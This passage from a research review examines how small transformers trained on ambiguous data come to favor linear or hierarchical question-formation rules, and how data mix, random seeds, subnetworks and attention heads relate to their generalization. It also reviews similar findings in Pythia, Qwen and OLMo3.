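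Ahuja and colleagues repeated the pruning every 1,000 steps. They could find the linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full model's OOD accuracy was only 5%. Both remained until the end of training, even as the full model moved toward the hierarchical rule, though the linear subnetwork's accuracy had some early spikes. Pruning networks with random weights produced neither subnetwork, so pruning alone does not create them.

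Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis also added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. The full model then reached perfect out-of-distribution accuracy within a few thousand steps, without swings, and they found no subnetwork that followed the linear rule in a search over 128 pruning settings. When the added examples fit only the linear rule, they found no subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule.

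These results support the first half of the competition account, that both rules are present in the same model, but they do not connect the two subnetworks to the two sentence types. Ahuja and colleagues removed the ambiguity from the training data, whereas Qin and colleagues' mixtures are all ambiguous and differ only in which sentences the model copies. Pruning models trained on different mixtures would test this connection more directly. If center-embedded copies strengthen the hierarchical subnetwork, it should appear earlier, or need fewer heads, as the share of these copies grows.

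Another result from Ahuja and colleagues does not fit the account well. Models with one attention head per layer had an average OOD accuracy of about 70%, higher than the 60% of models with four heads per layer, but on average, pruning the one-head models revealed neither subnetwork. A six-layer model with one head per layer has only six heads to remove, so pruning heads may be too coarse to reveal the subnetworks. If the subnetworks really are absent, a model can learn to prefer the hierarchical rule without competition between two subnetworks.

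Murty and colleagues found other evidence that models that fail the OOD test may still have learned about structure. They identified the tree that best approximates a transformer's computation on each sentence and compared it with the correct syntax tree. The match improved during training in all their models, including those that never adopted the hierarchical rule. A model can evidently have roughly the right tree without using it to form questions.

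### Separate rules or shared parts

A network that learns two rules may use some of the same parts for both. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested the competition account, in which separate subnetworks compete, on BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. They trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models first rely on shortcuts such as word overlap, and start to do well on harder sentences much later. If separate subnetworks competed, those that generalize should share few attention heads with those that don't, and the model should need fewer parts once one that generalizes has taken over. Instead, the same nine heads appeared in every subnetwork they extracted, and the number of parts needed to match the full model on the harder sentences rose sharply as it generalized. Removing heads from this shared core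 made the full model much worse on those sentences, so its ability to generalize was built on top of the shortcuts.

Something similar could be true of the grammar models. Both question rules require a model to recognize auxiliaries and move one to the front, and they differ only in which one. The linear and hierarchical subnetworks could therefore share the heads that perform these steps. Evidence from classic grokking supports this idea. *Where Grokking Happens (2026)* concludes that small transformers recode a circuit that already exists during memorization and do not simply switch from one module to another.

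Mechanisms that share parts can still compete. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers (2026)*, competition means that as one subcircuit improves, it reduces the gradient, the error signal that drives the development of the other. The study also found a critical level of data diversity, below which models memorize and above which they switch abruptly to a general solution. If the same kind of competition occurs when models learn to form questions, it would help explain why the hierarchical rule comes late, since the linear rule already predicts the training questions correctly and leaves little error to learn from. It does not obviously explain why some runs later move back toward the linear rule.

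Mechanisms from early in training can also affect a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs without affecting its behavior on familiar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), including Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Some one-layer models classified at least 99% of in-distribution strings correctly but judged out-of-distribution strings by their first bracket alone. That shortcut gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so the models could not have been relying on it for familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. The shortcut governed the final behavior only of models trained without weight decay, which keeps weights small and may remove unused circuits.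 A leftover linear mechanism could affect the grammar models in the same way, although nobody has shown that it causes their swings.

None of this explains why runs with some seeds settle while others keep fluctuating. Timing may be part of the reason. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile (2026)* reports that all ten seeds of a tiny model learned to add numbers modulo 10, but the sudden improvement came after anywhere from about 320 to 760 passes through the data. When training length is fixed, a run that would have settled later looks the same as one that never would. Longer training does not remove the differences between seeds, however. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 seeds per mixture for 600,000 steps and still found models with each rule.

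## How far the learned rule can be predicted

The composition of the training data reliably predicts which rule a particular run will learn only when that composition is near an extreme. For example, every run that Qin and colleagues trained with 1% center-embedded copies favored the linear rule, so another run would very probably do the same. For data in general, they write that composition determines "the likelihood of training outcomes", which is a prediction about the share of runs that will learn each rule. Mixed data also makes a run less likely to settle on a rule at all, though some runs still do.

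### Eighty seeds per mixture

Zhao and colleagues, including Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, measured the shares on the question task with 80 seeds per mixture and trained each run twice as long as in the original study.

Mean OOD accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80% when 10% of the copies were center-embedded. The runs fell into two groups, one at 0% and the other between 80% and 100%, so at least about four-fifths of them must have been in the upper group. Runs also split into two groups when 90% or 100% of the copies were center-embedded, so some learned the linear rule even when the data had no right-branching copies.

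Zhao and colleagues write that more center-embedded sentences make the hierarchical rule more likely. The jump at 10% fits this claim, but their results show no clear rise at higher percentages. One of the histograms for the 90% and 100% mixtures shows a mean of 68.8%, lower than the figure for 10%. With 80 runs per mixture, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

In Qin and colleagues' study, data dominated by right-branching copies usually led to the linear rule. In Zhao and colleagues' longer runs, most models learned the hierarchical rule even with 90% right-branching copies. The extra training probably explains the difference, because models tend to adopt the hierarchical rule late. If so, data composition predicts the share of runs that learn each rule only for a given length of training. The shares at 300,000 steps would test this directly, but Zhao and colleagues do not report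 them.

The two groups may also have been easier to see in the later study because longer training gave more runs time to settle, although final accuracy alone cannot confirm that they did. The split was visible among all 80 runs, whereas Qin and colleagues found a clear split only after leaving out unstable runs.

The linear runs at 100% seem to conflict with another original finding, that varied center-embedded copies reliably lead to the hierarchical rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their data may not have been diverse enough. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because the original diversity experiment measured reliability by rule commitment, which counts runs that settle on either rule. The right-branching questions in the training data could also favor the linear rule.

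Model depth also affects how predictable the results are. When 90% of the copies were center-embedded, the three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that three layers are too few to learn either rule systematically. A three-layer run's score is easier to predict than a six-layer run's, but it does not correspond to a rule. The model might apply a fixed mixture of strategies, or its accuracy might still have been fluctuating when training stopped.

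Accuracy can make models appear to fall into separate groups when they don't. It counts each answer as right or wrong, so a small change in a model's probabilities can turn many wrong answers into right ones at once. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured negative log likelihood, −log p, which changes smoothly with p, the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Models trained on the 90% mixture still formed separate groups. The split was statistically significant under Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak.

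### Partly reset language models

Zhao and colleagues see the grammar results as one case of a wider pattern. They also trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually. That share is therefore easier to extrapolate than the result of any one run.

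Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis looked for the same pattern in larger models using Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Training such models from scratch many times would cost too much, so they took a pretrained model, reset the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained the whole model further. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

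With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the versions split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or higher. With more than 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with 10%. The main text reports 80 versions of this larger model per mixture, but an appendix reports 20. The smaller model's split at 10% also appeared in negative log likelihood (p < 0.001), while the distribution of its general language-modeling loss had a single smooth peak.

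The Qwen experiment supports the idea that data composition determines how likely an outcome is, and extends it to models pretrained on ordinary text. It does not test which of two workable rules a model learns, because the lower group failed at the task, whereas every question-formation model passed the in-distribution test. The 80 versions also started from the same pretrained weights except in the replaced layers, so they were not equivalent to 80 separate training runs.

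### Predicting behavior from attention

If the training data shows only how likely a model is to learn each rule, the trained model's internals might reveal which one it learned. Li and colleagues tested this by examining attention heads only on familiar inputs, then predicting behavior on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues' bracket data fits two rules. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The out-of-distribution (OOD) strings, such as ")(", have equal numbers but break the nesting. In the 180 models with two or three layers, Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Of the models with such a head, 96% followed the nesting rule on more than half of the OOD strings. But 32% of the models that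 followed the nesting rule this often had no such head.

They also compared predictions from the attention heads with predictions from three settings alone (depth, width and weight decay). They scored both by AUROC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, so 0.5 is chance. On a random selection of held-out models, the settings scored 0.95 and the heads 0.85. On combinations of depth and weight decay missing from the data used to fit the predictor, the heads did better, scoring 0.73 while the settings scored 0.54.

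The experiment on question formation is closer to the problem that Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis raised, because its 79 models had the same settings and differed essentially only in random seed. Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the model began the question. The head had to do this in at least 80% of familiar examples. Their reported precision and recall imply these counts:

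| | OOD accuracy above 50% | OOD accuracy of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Head present (59 models) | 45 | 14 |
| Head absent (20 models) | 8 | 12 |

Models with the head were almost twice as likely to favor the hierarchical rule (76% compared with 40%). However, 53 of the 79 models favored it overall, so guessing "hierarchical" every time would be right for 67% of them. Guessing by whether a model has the head raises this only to 72%. The improvement may be small partly because the main auxiliary in a familiar question is also the first, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would meet the same criterion and suit the linear rule just as well.

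The heads do not seem to cause the behavior they predict. When Li and colleagues replaced the heads' attention with average or uniform attention, mean out-of-distribution accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Flattening all attention in the bracket models made those with one common type of nesting-related head follow the nesting rule more often.

Li and colleagues predicted the question models' behavior at 300,000 steps by examining the models at that same checkpoint. Their method can help diagnose a finished model without OOD examples, but they did not test whether it can predict early in training how a run will turn out. Fixing only one source of randomness does not make the outcome predictable either. In the bracket models, changing the initial weights had about as much effect as changing the order of the examples, and either could shift OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage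 points.

### Larger models and other tasks

Qin and colleagues caution that their findings "may not generalize to larger scale or multitask settings". Several later studies describe similar behavior in other settings, but only some vary the training data.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of Pythia, a family of language models built for research. Researchers now have ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these models to find out when particular abilities appear. In one test, a model had to complete the second copy of a repeated list of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten models at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. The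 ability appeared abruptly, at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models.

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement to attention. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint with an ability into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The results depend on the seed, much as the grammar results do, but the Pythia comparison does not vary the data mixture, so it does not test the claim about data. Models in these tests also kept an ability once they had it, whereas OOD accuracy in unstable grammar runs rises and falls.

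Another experiment by Baherwani and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of data. They trained 160-million-parameter models on nested brackets or on sequences generated by simple local rules before training them on ordinary text. Both kinds of data made one form of repetition appear earlier, but neither consistently helped with completing numbered patterns. As with the copying examples, training on the structure in one kind of data affected performance on another. However, the experiment used only four seeds and did not test which of two rules the models would learn.

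Differences between seeds may shrink as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that after an earlier period of divergence, the predictions of larger models become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models do not. They measured the average difference in next-word predictions, which could miss disagreement on the rare sentences where the two grammar rules differ.

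Much larger models can also switch between shallow and general solutions during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a May 2026 blog post by Wen, Wu and colleagues, followed the open models OLMo3 and Apertus, which have 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. It used prompts in which a shallow pattern gives the wrong answer. In one, the answers to three arithmetic problems happen to be 1, 2 and 3, but the answer to the fourth is 8. A model that just continues the sequence answers 4. On prompts of this type, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or word pieces) of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Accuracy on ordinary tests changed smoothly.

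These swings resemble those in question formation, but in a model more than a thousand times as large. Wen and colleagues also tested whether data could control the swings. They continued training one OLMo3 checkpoint on text from periods in which the model had moved toward either the shallow or the general solution. Its behavior then stayed steady in the intended direction, while training on randomly chosen text left it swinging. This supports the broad claim that data affects which solution a model uses. However, the researchers chose the text by its effect on the model, not by a property such as sentence structure, so the result does not show how to predict behavior from the text itself. The test also covered only one checkpoint and one type of prompt.

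Wen and colleagues had little success with predictors based on the complexity of a model's internal activity. When they chose the best layer for each measure, many had average correlations with generalization of 0.45 to 0.54, but random values chosen the same way reached 0.4.

The most direct test of the claim about diversity is in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), which also used small models. Li and Webb trained networks to complete patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens. In one condition, each token always played the same role in training, either A or B, so a model could fit the training data by learning the abstract pattern or by memorizing each token's role. Accuracy on new examples of the same kind was near its maximum. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens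 failed, while models with a much larger vocabulary still did well.

The result supports the claim that more varied data favors a general rule even when a shortcut fits equally well. However, Li and Webb varied the number of tokens, not the number of syntax trees. They also ran only three to five seeds per condition, too few to measure how often each outcome occurs. Training length mattered here too, because some models with small vocabularies first used a solution based on token statistics and developed the abstract mechanism only long after their accuracy had leveled off.

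### Variation between runs

Saphra has argued for years that researchers should study how models change during training as well as the finished product. In a September 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she said that small events early in training can steer a model "in ways that it can't recover from", and that much research "acts as though random variation between training runs doesn't exist". She sees this variation as a useful tool as well as a problem. If a structure inside the model and a behavior occur together across many seeds, with everything else held constant, they are probably linked. Li and colleagues used this approach to study attention heads.

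The grammar experiments support her point about neglected variation more directly than her point about early events. The runs Qin and colleagues plotted diverged only after the training loss had leveled off. An earlier difference in the weights could still have caused the divergence, but the accuracy curves cannot show such a difference.

Some runs also change course during training. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Saphra described text classifiers that fell into separate groups depending on the random seed. She and her coauthors first had to rule out that one group was just at an earlier stage of training. In their checkpoints, models near the center of a group became more firmly part of it as training continued, but some other models moved to the group that generalized better.

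Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons for large models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies seldom share checkpoints from the middle of training, and that outsiders have access to more than one run of a large model even more rarely. The largest Pythia model with ten seeds has 410 million parameters. For the much larger OLMo3 and Apertus models, Wen and colleagues had many checkpoints but followed only one run of each. A single run cannot show whether a model's behavior is typical of models trained on the same data or the result of an unusual seed.
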